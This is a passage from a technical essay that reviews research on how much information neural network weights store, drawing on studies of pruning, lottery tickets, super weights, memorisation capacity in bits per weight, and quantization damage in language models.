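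The formula gives far fewer bits per weight than the experiment used. Urdshals and colleagues obtained coefficients in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. For a model with a billion weights, a coefficient of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, while the coarsest grid their method allows takes 2 bits. The formula drops constants and applies to very small tolerances, so the experiment can at most test the trend it predicts.

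Nobody knows the true coefficients of large language models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states that calculating them exactly isn't generally feasible for models with very many weights. Researchers can check estimates against known values mainly in deep linear networks. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates change with *n*β, that the sampler lacks a full theoretical guarantee for neural networks, and that the gap between estimated and true values is probably large.

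Ji and colleagues show that part of this sensitivity comes from the same constant that causes problems for effective dimensionality. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate is exactly half the effective dimensionality, with *z* = γ/(*n*β). Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 and *n*β to 30, so *z* is 10. If the sampler worked as intended, directions with a curvature well below 10 would contribute little to the estimate, which may help explain the low estimates.

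Standard samplers also move the weights too far. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that these samplers moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the researchers studied only weight settings that preserved the predictions, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At one typical threshold, the terms beyond curvature changed the estimate by only 0.03%. Curvature fails in principle at points like the centre of the cross, but it gave nearly the same answer as the full loss in the region they could measure.

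The estimates are also task-specific. On artificial bracket strings, their ranking of the model's components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a ranking based on the effect of deleting each component. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16.

### Directions and single weights

Even an exact learning coefficient λ would count directions, not weights. Suppose 1,000 weights affect the loss only through their sum s, and the loss is (s − 1)². Only one direction changes the loss and the other 999 are flat, so λ is ½ at every minimum.

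If every weight is 0.001, removing one raises the loss by only 0.000001, but removing half of them raises it by 0.25. If one weight is 1 and the other 999 are 0, removing the zeros doesn't change the loss, but removing the nonzero weight raises it by 1. The two settings compute the same function and have the same learning coefficient, and a path along flat directions connects them. The number of removable weights therefore depends on where along those directions training stops, and on whether the remaining weights can adjust afterwards.

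## How many weights can be removed

Suppose two neurons in a trained network are identical. Each outputs 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and a neuron in the next layer responds when the sum of the two outputs is at least 0.5. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other still brings the sum to 1. Removing both leaves the network unable to detect cats. If we tested the neurons by removing one at a time, we would class both as useless, although the network needs one of them.

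If two neurons duplicate each other, either can be removed, but only while the other remains. This makes them redundant rather than useless, since a useless neuron, such as one whose outgoing weights are all zero, can be removed regardless of what else has been removed. In a network made up of 500 redundant pairs, testing neurons one at a time would find 1,000 dispensable neurons, even though only 500 can be removed together.

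Redundant neurons can also look essential. If two neurons always produce the same output, the next neuron averages them, and later layers depend on the exact average, then removing one of the two halves the average and does damage. Doubling the other neuron's outgoing weight would repair this completely. The number of weights that can be removed therefore depends on whether the remaining weights can be adjusted.

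### Scoring weights for removal

Pruning sets weights to zero, and sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero. Even for 100 weights, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which half to remove, so nobody can try them all. Most pruning methods instead score each weight and remove those with the lowest scores.

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed the classic score in 1989, in a paper called *Optimal Brain Damage*. Changing one weight by Δ*w* changes the loss by approximately

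*g*Δ*w* + ½*h*(Δ*w*)²,

where *g* is the slope and *h* the curvature. Removing a weight of value *w* means that Δ*w* = −*w*, so the loss changes by −*gw* + ½*hw*². At the end of training the slope should be close to zero, which leaves the score

½*hw*².

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.005. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it would remove the more important weight before the other.

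The score also differs from tolerance to noise, because a removable weight can still have a value that training had to fix precisely. A weight of exactly zero scores zero whatever its curvature, since removing it changes nothing. But if its curvature is 100, it must stay very close to zero, and in the earlier example such a weight held about 4.1 nats.

Scoring weights separately causes the same problem as testing neurons separately. Suppose the loss is 50(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² and both weights are 0.5. Each has a curvature of 100 and a score of 12.5. Removing both raises the loss by 50, twice the sum of their scores, but removing one and raising the other to 1 leaves the loss unchanged. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) explain in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that LeCun's method uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, which leaves out such interactions.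 A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries.

Methods for large models therefore approximate the curvature. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace it with a running average of each weight's squared slope, which the usual training algorithm already keeps and which estimates the Fisher information. They tested this score on a language model with 125 million weights, removing 90% of them and training the rest further. The resulting perplexity was 43.8, compared with 47.6 for the better of two versions of magnitude pruning.

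### Lottery tickets

*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly removed 90% or more of the weights in older and smaller networks. This raised the question of why anyone needed to train the large network at all, but small networks trained from scratch usually did worse.

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, pruned it, returned the surviving weights to their original starting values and trained only those. The small network reached the accuracy of the large one. They proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for at most the same number of steps.

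Experiments have supported the hypothesis in many settings. Frankle and Carbin also offered an explanation, which they described as an untested conjecture. It holds that training finds a well-initialised subnetwork, and that larger networks train more easily because they contain more candidates. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that many people have wrongly treated evidence for the hypothesis as evidence for the conjecture.

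One test of the conjecture used a task that a network with four hidden neurons can learn perfectly from some starting weights but not from others. Each run began with starting weights that had led to success, plus one randomly initialised neuron. If a winning ticket were enough, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The extra neuron changes the loss on which the other four are trained, so it can keep them from reaching the solution they found without it. In a larger image classifier, adding back connections chosen to oppose a ticket's first training step also worsened performance.

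The conjecture also predicts too large a benefit from width. A layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group failed independently 90% of the time, all 70 would fail in fewer than one run in a thousand. Martinelli and colleagues measured the failure rate at several widths and found that it fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups share neurons and affect one another's training, so they don't fail independently.

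Their alternative explanation is that extra weights help gradient descent escape poor minima. In a small network, it can stop at a point where a small step in any direction increases the loss. Adding a neuron adds directions, and one of them may reduce the loss and lead to a better solution. A weight can therefore be important during training but contribute little afterwards. If this is right, a trained network could contain many removable weights, but the explanation doesn't predict how many.

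### Does the core stay the same size?

If training finds a small solution inside a large network, making the network wider should add only removable weights. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024), using small image classifiers of different widths. After training, they removed the smallest 2% of each layer's weights, measured accuracy, and repeated until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They did not retrain, because they wanted to measure the solution the network had learned. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits. The last column shows what the result would be if the number of weights needed at the standard width were enough at every width.

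| Width relative to standard | Weights | Share needed | Number needed | Share needed if the number stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | about 17,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | about 64,000 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | about 115,000 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | about 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | about 622,000 | 6.0% |

The widest network could lose a larger share of its weights than the others, but it still needed more weights than the next widest had in total. In residual networks, a deeper design, the share needed was between 53% and 55% at every width. This is evidence against a core of fixed size. The share needed also depended on the training algorithm. At the standard width, one convolutional network needed 43% of its weights after training with one algorithm and 29% with another.

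The share of weights needed can stay constant as networks get wider even if the extra weights only duplicate existing ones. For example, doubling a network's width by copying every hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights leaves its function unchanged. Magnitude pruning would remove all the copies of a weight together, so the share needed would also stay the same. The results for residual networks are therefore consistent both with full use of the extra weights and with pure duplication.

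Merging neurons can exploit duplication that deletion can't. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, prove how far merging can go in principle. They treat each neuron as a point whose *m* coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. If the weights are bounded, the points must crowd together as the layer widens. The method takes a tight cluster, keeps a few of its neurons and increases their outgoing weights to make up for the others. It chooses these increases to preserve the cluster's average, the spread around it, and further statistics of this kind up to order *k*. A layer of *d* neurons can shrink in this way to a number proportional to at most

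(log(*d*/ε))^*m*,

where ε is the permitted error. No method can do better in every case, apart from a constant factor.

The theorem assumes that the order of the neurons makes no difference, that the function is smooth, and that *m* stays fixed as the layer widens. It covers one wide layer, and the rate for deep networks is still an open question. In an experiment on a function of two variables, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and a version compressed to 1,000 before training had nearly identical losses throughout training.

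The theorem gives no useful limit for language models. Preserving the statistics up to order *k* can take as many as (*m* + *k*)!/(*m*! *k*!) neurons, which is 56 when *m* is 3 and *k* is 5. When *m* is 4,096 weights per neuron, a modest number for a language model, even *k* = 2 can take 8.4 million neurons, far more than any layer has. The researchers suggest that real data may have only about ten effective dimensions. But if *m* is 10 and *d* is 10,000, the formula still gives about four billion, leaving aside constants and the permitted error. The proof concerns crowding in wide layers and applies to both trained and random weights, so it doesn't depend on what a network has learned.

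### Pruning language models without retraining

Most methods for pruning language models work in one shot. They run a small sample of text through the model and prune each layer so that its output on the sample changes as little as possible. These methods usually hit what Lee and colleagues call a "sparsity wall", where performance deteriorates sharply once more than about 50–60% of the weights are removed. Small errors in early layers build up as they pass through later ones, and matching every layer's original output is a stricter requirement than predicting text well. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 30–50% of the weights could be removed without retraining before performance collapsed.

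These limits apply to weights removed one by one from anywhere in a matrix. Removing whole neurons and attention heads does more damage. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) removed them from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and adjusted the remaining neurons' weights to compensate. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 6.4 to 39 at 50% sparsity and to 644 at 90%. The removable weights seem to be mostly scattered through neurons and heads that are needed.

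### Pruning with continued training

Lee and colleagues argue that the limit on sparsity comes from the pruning method rather than the models. Their own method, ELSA, trains the model to predict text while pulling its weights towards a sparse copy, which it updates during training. They report reaching almost 90% sparsity "without significant performance degradation". However, Jang and colleagues report that at 90% sparsity ELSA raised the WikiText-2 perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, from 5.47 to 26.97, an increase of 1.6 nats in the loss.

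Jang and colleagues, an overlapping team, did considerably better. They trained each model on a further 524 million tokens, about eight times as many as ELSA used. In the first half of training they raised the sparsity in 50 stages, using the curvature-based score to choose which weights to remove from the whole model, and in the second half they trained the remaining weights. The table compares their results for LLaMA-2-7B with those of SparseGPT, a one-shot method, both alone and followed by the same amount of training. The last column gives the increase in loss from gradual pruning in nats, which is the logarithm of the new perplexity divided by the original.

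| Sparsity | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then training | Gradual pruning | Rise in loss, gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 0 |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 0.32 nats |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 | 0.75 nats |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 | 0.90 nats |
| 99% | no valid result | 35.53 | 19.67 | 1.28 nats |

Most of the improvement comes from the additional training. Even with magnitude pruning, which alone raised perplexity to about 44,000 at 70% sparsity, training brought perplexity down to 7.72. Gradual pruning made a large difference only at the highest sparsities.

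### Strong performance or heavy damage?

Jang and colleagues describe the pruned models as retaining "strong performance", and a perplexity below 20 is remarkable for a model with 1% of its weights left. But most weights are uninformative only if removing them does little harm, and removing even 70% of the weights does more harm than that.

The 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model has a perplexity of 4.88, which is 0.11 nats better than the 7-billion-weight model's 5.47. Removing 70% of the larger model's weights raises its perplexity to 6.64. That is a loss increase of 0.31 nats, nearly three times the difference between the two original models, and it leaves the pruned model 0.19 nats worse than the smaller original. Some disadvantage is to be expected, since the pruned model has only about 3.9 billion weights left, but the removed weights clearly did more than duplicate the rest.

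Pruning looks better when a pruned model is compared with an ordinary model of the same size. A model with 1.3 billion weights pruned by 90.5% reached a perplexity of 25.2, while an ordinary model from the same family, with about as many weights as the pruned model had left, reached 27.6. In another family, a model with 1.5 billion weights pruned by 67% reached 12.0, against 12.9 for an ordinary model with half a billion. These gains are only 0.07 to 0.09 nats. A pruned model is slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size, but not nearly as good as the large model it came from.

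Other tests show more damage than perplexity does. Across seven multiple-choice tests, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 59.7% before pruning, 52.1% at 70% sparsity and 42.3% at 90%. Guessing would score about 36%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 87.6% of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning, 28.1% at 70% sparsity and 2.4% at 90%. In one example at 70% sparsity, it worked out a worker's hourly overtime rate but did not multiply it by the hours. Average scores can also hide which facts and skills a pruned model has lost.

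These results show little sign that the share of removable weights grows with model size, as it should if training finds a small solution and leaves the other weights idle. At 70% sparsity, the loss rose by 0.32 nats in the model with 7 billion weights, 0.31 in the one with 13 billion, and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion. At 99%, the increases were 1.28, 1.51 and 1.45 nats. The comparison isn't decisive, because Qwen2.5-32B comes from a different family and the larger models had less retraining per weight.

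Removing a weight doesn't remove all of its information, because a pruned network must still record which weights are zero. At 95% sparsity, recording the positions can take up to 0.29 bits per original weight, or 5.7 bits per remaining weight. This is partly why the pruned LLaMA-2-7B took up about a sixth as much memory as the original instead of a twentieth.

### What retraining does

A pruned network that works after retraining may have needed the removed weights before retraining. At 90% sparsity, every one-shot pruning method that Jang and colleagues tried left LLaMA-2-7B useless until they retrained it. If the removed weights had been unnecessary, the network would have worked without them immediately. Retraining therefore had to change the remaining weights so that they took over the removed weights' work, or at least stopped depending on them.

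More retraining also makes more weights removable. Gradual pruning to 90% sparsity gave a perplexity of 18.84 with 67 million tokens of training, and 11.60 with 524 million tokens and a better selection of text. Both runs started from the same network, so the difference can't be due to how many of its weights were in use.

Jang and colleagues compared gradual pruning with removing all the chosen weights in one step, using the same score to choose the weights and the same amount of training. At 70% sparsity the perplexities differed by only 0.01, but at 99% one-step pruning gave a perplexity 8.68 higher. A gradual schedule gives the network time to move what it has learned into the weights that will remain.

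*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes language models that had some of their layers removed and were then trained as text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. The final training loss depended more on the number of weights left than on the share of layers left. This further supports rebuilding, since it is what one would expect if retraining makes the best of whatever capacity is left. The encoders lost little when 30–50% of the model was removed, but encoding a passage may need less of a model than predicting text does.

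Retraining used far less text than the models' original training, though, so most of the pruned models' knowledge must have come from the weights that survived. Pruning with retraining therefore seems to measure how small a network can be and still do a job, given a good starting point. Pruning without retraining is closer to measuring how many weights the trained network uses, but it counts redundant weights as necessary whenever the remaining weights would need to adjust to make up for their removal.

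### Super weights

Removing a single weight can ruin a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual weights, which they called super weights, whose removal increased perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, whose researchers took part in the work, removing one super weight from Llama-7B left the model unable to produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

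Super weights usually lie in the down-projection of an early layer, where each produces one exceptionally large activation. Because every layer adds its output to its input, that activation persists through the rest of the model, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. It makes very common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, the model assigns these words far too much probability, and words that carry meaning become less likely.

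Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. Removing two weights from a model with 1.28 billion raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They then removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, with no measurable effect. This shows only that a weight's size is a poor way to find super weights, although they take it as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. The original method looks for spikes in the activations instead, and these five models may have super weights elsewhere.

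Other ways of choosing which weights to remove lead to similar collapses. Datta and colleagues ranked each weight by its value multiplied by its slope, the term that LeCun's score leaves out. Removing about 1,500 of the 3 billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in two million, brought its average score close to zero on most of their tests. Choosing the same number by size or slope alone did much less damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that removing three neurons made a model with 72 billion weights collapse.

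A model can fail without a super weight, but it can't have stored its knowledge there, because the weight is a single 16-bit number. The other weights still hold what the model learned, but they were trained with the large activation present and don't work properly without it. A weight can be important in this way and still be a poor place to store new learning. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of the 1.28-billion-weight model on science questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%.

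*Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that a small set of weights has a disproportionate influence on a language model and that the vast majority have very little. The remaining weights may still matter together, because small effects can add up, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equal weights that affect the loss only through their sum.

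## How much each weight can store

Pruning measures how much worse a network performs without certain weights, not how much information those weights store. To measure a network's capacity, researchers train it on random data and count the bits it stores. Most of these experiments give 2 to 4 bits per weight. A modern language model trains on far more text than it could store at that rate, and some researchers conclude that it must be filled to capacity. That conclusion also assumes that training uses the available capacity, which is harder to establish.

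### Memorising random tokens

A model that gives a piece of data probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose the data are sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model that has never seen the sequence can't do better on average. If a trained model needs only 100 bits, the other 604 must come from its weights. For a training set *D*, the total memorised is

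*M*(*D*) = Σ (bits in each sequence − bits the trained model needs to encode it).

Capacity is the largest value of *M*(*D*) over all data sets. In practice, researchers enlarge the data set until *M* stops rising.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, some on random tokens and others on ordinary text. On random tokens, the total information a model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could store about 5,100 of the 704-bit random sequences completely. If it trained on 20,000 sequences, it would still store about 3.6 million bits, an average of 180 per sequence.

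Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised its capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so training evidently makes little use of the extra precision. Capacity is also far below the 10.6 bits of entropy in a typical stored weight.

A capacity figure is the most that a network has stored under a particular training procedure, so a better procedure might store more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a small language model on random tokens. The model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the total was still rising slowly.

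### Memorisation and generalisation

A model may predict a training sentence well because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned the language. Morris and colleagues call information about the particular data set unintended memorisation, and information about the process that produces such data generalisation. A model that has learned to add can predict the end of "312 + 459 = 771" without having stored that line, but it can predict a stranger's telephone number only if it has stored the number. Nobody knows the true process behind ordinary text, so they use a reference model that has learned the general patterns of such text in its place. Unintended memorisation is then measured by how much further the tested model shortens an encoding of the text, beyond what the reference model achieves.

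As the amount of text grew, the models memorised until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a general rule takes up 100,000 bits of capacity and saves 5 bits on every passage, while using the same capacity to memorise saves 100,000 bits in total. With 1,000 passages, the rule saves only 5,000 bits, so memorising is the better use of the space. With a million passages, the rule saves 5 million bits, 50 times as much as memorising.

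Morris and colleagues call this transition "grokking", a word that usually describes a network that fits its training data early and learns to predict new data much later. But a network can generalise before its capacity is full. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, in which results wrap round like the hours on a clock. Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise every training answer learned the rule without memorising first.

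Learning speed seemed to matter more than storage capacity. For each model size, Song and Ye measured how long a network took to learn the rule and to memorise the same amount of random data. The delay between fitting the training answers and generalising became consistent at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. The networks were tiny and trained on one task, but the results show that spare capacity alone does not make a network memorise.

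### Why the figures differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store using facts instead of random tokens. They invented people, gave them random birth dates, universities and employers, and wrote these details into short English biographies. Models stored about 2 bits of these facts per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

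Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from what the researchers counted. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count what the weights stored about English. Their models also learned facts in a form they could use to answer questions, whereas a model trained on random tokens only has to reproduce those tokens.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used three-part facts like "Paris, capital of, France" instead of English sentences, and chose the last part at random. They looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a set. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed each fact up to 40,000 times, but the models for the six largest sets still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. Requiring perfect recall may have lowered this figure, since a model that is slightly too small can store most of the facts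 and still fail.

Song and Ye's networks stored about 0.79 bits per weight on random data. The networks had about 5,600 to 20,700 weights, and the bit count included only one predicted token per example. Training also switched off a fifth of certain activations at random and pulled the weights strongly towards zero, two common ways to discourage memorising. The figure is useful for comparing networks trained this way, but it is weak evidence of how much large language models can store.

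Tan, Du and Feng were mainly interested in adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per new weight on their small model, but such a figure can depend heavily on another part of the network. In one experiment, an adapter on a frozen network of random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight because the network's outputs were too small to express confident predictions. Adding a single trainable number that scaled the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits.

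| Study | What the network stored | Weights counted | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | All | 3.51–3.83 |
| Tan, Du and Feng | Random tokens | All | 3.95 |
| Tan, Du and Feng | Random tokens | Adapter only | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | All | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | All | 2, or 1 with fewer repetitions |
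| Song and Ye | Random labels | All | 0.79 |

### The argument that language models are full

Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, while its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. This capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token. If each token contains 3 unpredictable bits, as assumed earlier, the training text contains 45 trillion, more than 1,500 times what the model could store.

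These numbers support the earlier argument that training should keep adding detail until the weights have no capacity left. The capacity figure is accurate enough for this argument, because even if it were off by a factor of ten, there would still be far more text than the weights could store. But the argument also assumes that ordinary training uses all of the capacity, which is doubtful. Capacity measured on random data limits what similar training can store, but a model may store far less than that limit.

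Capacity experiments repeat the same data hundreds or thousands of times, but an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a language model's training data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, cutting the repetitions from 1,000 to 100 halved the amount stored. At 100 repetitions, when seven out of every eight training tokens came from "junk" text without useful knowledge, the models stored a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The same weights could therefore have stored much more useful knowledge, although they may have been storing junk instead.

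Fine-tuning can leave nearly all of an adapter's capacity unused. Tan, Du and Feng trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit sums, which raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 95%. The adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, although it had room for 4.4 million at 2 bits per weight. This is weak evidence about the original training of a language model, because a model that can add can get sums right without storing them individually. When the researchers planted random two-digit secrets in the training data for another task, the adapter stored 92% of the secrets' bits.

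*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights suggests, both because training discourages pure memorisation and because structured knowledge crowds out random facts. The first effect would leave capacity unused, while the second would fill it with structured knowledge.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the best evidence that size limits how much ordinary models store. Li tested models on facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the logarithm of the number of weights explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, within measurement error. This suggests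 that older models had little unused capacity, since better training should otherwise have let newer ones answer more questions correctly. But the same pattern would appear if every generation left the same fraction unused.

The measurement is also imprecise. A critique, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's scoring inflated small models' results and that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The results above come from a version that dropped the scoring rule and removed 89 of the 1,400 questions. Even in this version, an estimate of a model's size from its accuracy can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

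The size of an ordinary model's stored weights also doesn't show how much of its capacity the model uses. Finzi and colleagues warn that this size can greatly overestimate the information in the weights, particularly in large models trained on relatively little data.

### Training length and tolerance to rounding

If longer training fills a model, its weights should become harder to round without damage. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this on models with 30 to 220 million weights, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. After training, they stored each weight with fewer bits and measured the rise in loss. It fitted the formula

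rise in loss = *C* (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) e^(−*P*/*c*),

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights, *P* the number of bits left per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since *a* and *b* were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per weight. For some models, training on more text improved the original but made the rounded version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models compress more information into their weights as they see more data.

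*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar trend in checkpoints of the Pythia models, where the damage grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.53, so ten times as many tokens would multiply the damage by about 3.4. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the loss from using 4-bit weights and activations still grew with the number of tokens when the model could adapt to rounding during training.

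The learning rate could also explain these results, which seem to support the view that models keep filling up. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed published models with up to 32 billion weights through training. Apart from an early rise, the rounding error of one 3-billion-weight model, SmolLM3, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It then rose sharply when the rate began to fall.

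They also trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate at different points, up to 100 billion tokens. The final rounding error was about the same each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original schedule, the damage grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in the one with 160 million.

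Rounding error can fall during further training. In SmolLM3 it fell when the developers trained the model to handle longer texts, rose in the next stage, and fell again during fine-tuning. If rounding error measured how full the weights were, it should fall only when the model discards what it has stored.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss rose abruptly as the learning rate fell, which probably explains why the same rounding did more damage. By the noise-tolerance measure, the weights then contained more information, because they needed greater precision. But most of this increase came in a short final stage with relatively little new text, so it can't measure how much text the weights stored. The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that later Pythia checkpoints were harder to compress, because Pythia's learning rate also fell during training. More text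 may still have some effect, since the error from rounding rose slightly even at a constant learning rate.

### How the bits are spread

An average of 3.6 bits per weight doesn't show how many weights store any information. A thousand weights could store 3.6 bits each, or 225 of them could store 16 bits each and the other 775 nothing. Total capacity would be 3,600 bits in both cases, and it would grow in proportion to the number of weights if the distribution of bits across weights stayed the same.

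Other results make the second arrangement unlikely in networks trained to their limit. Doubling the precision from 16 bits raised capacity by only 9%, but it should have raised it much more if a few weights had been using all 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the 2 bits of facts stored per weight. Since no weight can hold more than 8 bits after this rounding, at least a quarter of the weights must hold some information. Rounding to 4 bits cut the facts stored to 0.7 bits per weight.

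They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 parallel blocks, which used 8.8% of their weights for any one token. Capacity per weight fell by a factor of only 1.3. It would probably have fallen much further if a few of the blocks had held most of the facts.

However, storage isn't spread evenly across a network. Tan, Du and Feng compared adapters of nearly equal size in different parts of a small model. Adapters in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight, compared with 2.03 in the attention layers. In a larger model the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, although the attention result was sensitive to the learning rate. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still stored close to 2 bits per weight without any feed-forward layers, so facts don't have to be stored there.

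In the largest model of Basareh and colleagues, 99% of the weights were in the embedding table, which gives each token its own row of weights. At 32 bits each, the other 4,617 weights could hold at most about 148,000 bits, but the model had learned 49,920 facts containing about 700,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table. The researchers found that the number of weights outside the table needed to grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. That is much slower than the growth found in earlier experiments, but the table grew almost in proportion to the number of facts.

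Some information can't be assigned to single weights, as in the earlier example of two weights that affect the loss only through their sum.

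## Weights that matter only on rare inputs

Measures based on noise tolerance, curvature, the learning coefficient and pruning all start from an average loss, and an average requires a set of inputs. If an input *x* occurs with frequency *p*(*x*) and the network's loss on it is ℓ(*x*), the average is

*L* = Σ *p*(*x*) ℓ(*x*).

Changing a weight may greatly alter ℓ for a few inputs, but the formula multiplies each change in ℓ by the input's frequency. The same weight in the same network can therefore be informative on one set of inputs and uninformative on another.

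### One token in a billion

Suppose that removing some weights raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a billion and has no effect on the others. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the probability falls to about 0.00004, but the average loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats. The increase accepted when the Pythia models were compressed, 0.5 nats, is 50 million times as large. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) removed half the weights of a 7-billion-weight model with Wanda, a common one-shot method. This raised perplexity by 30%, which corresponds to a loss increase of 0.26 nats.

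Most tests would miss a token that appears once in a billion tokens. The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the activation it receives on a sample of text. Wang and Bagci used a sample of 65,536 tokens, which has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing such a token. If the sample doesn't contain it, and the activations that feed the weights it depends on are zero on all other text, those weights score zero and Wanda removes them first, however large they are.

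Averaging hides curvature in the same way. A curvature of 1,000 on that one token averages to 0.000001. With the settings from the one-weight example (β = 0.01 and *v* = 1), a weight with a curvature of 1,000 on every token holds 5.3 nats, while a weight with that curvature on only the one token holds about 0.0000000025.

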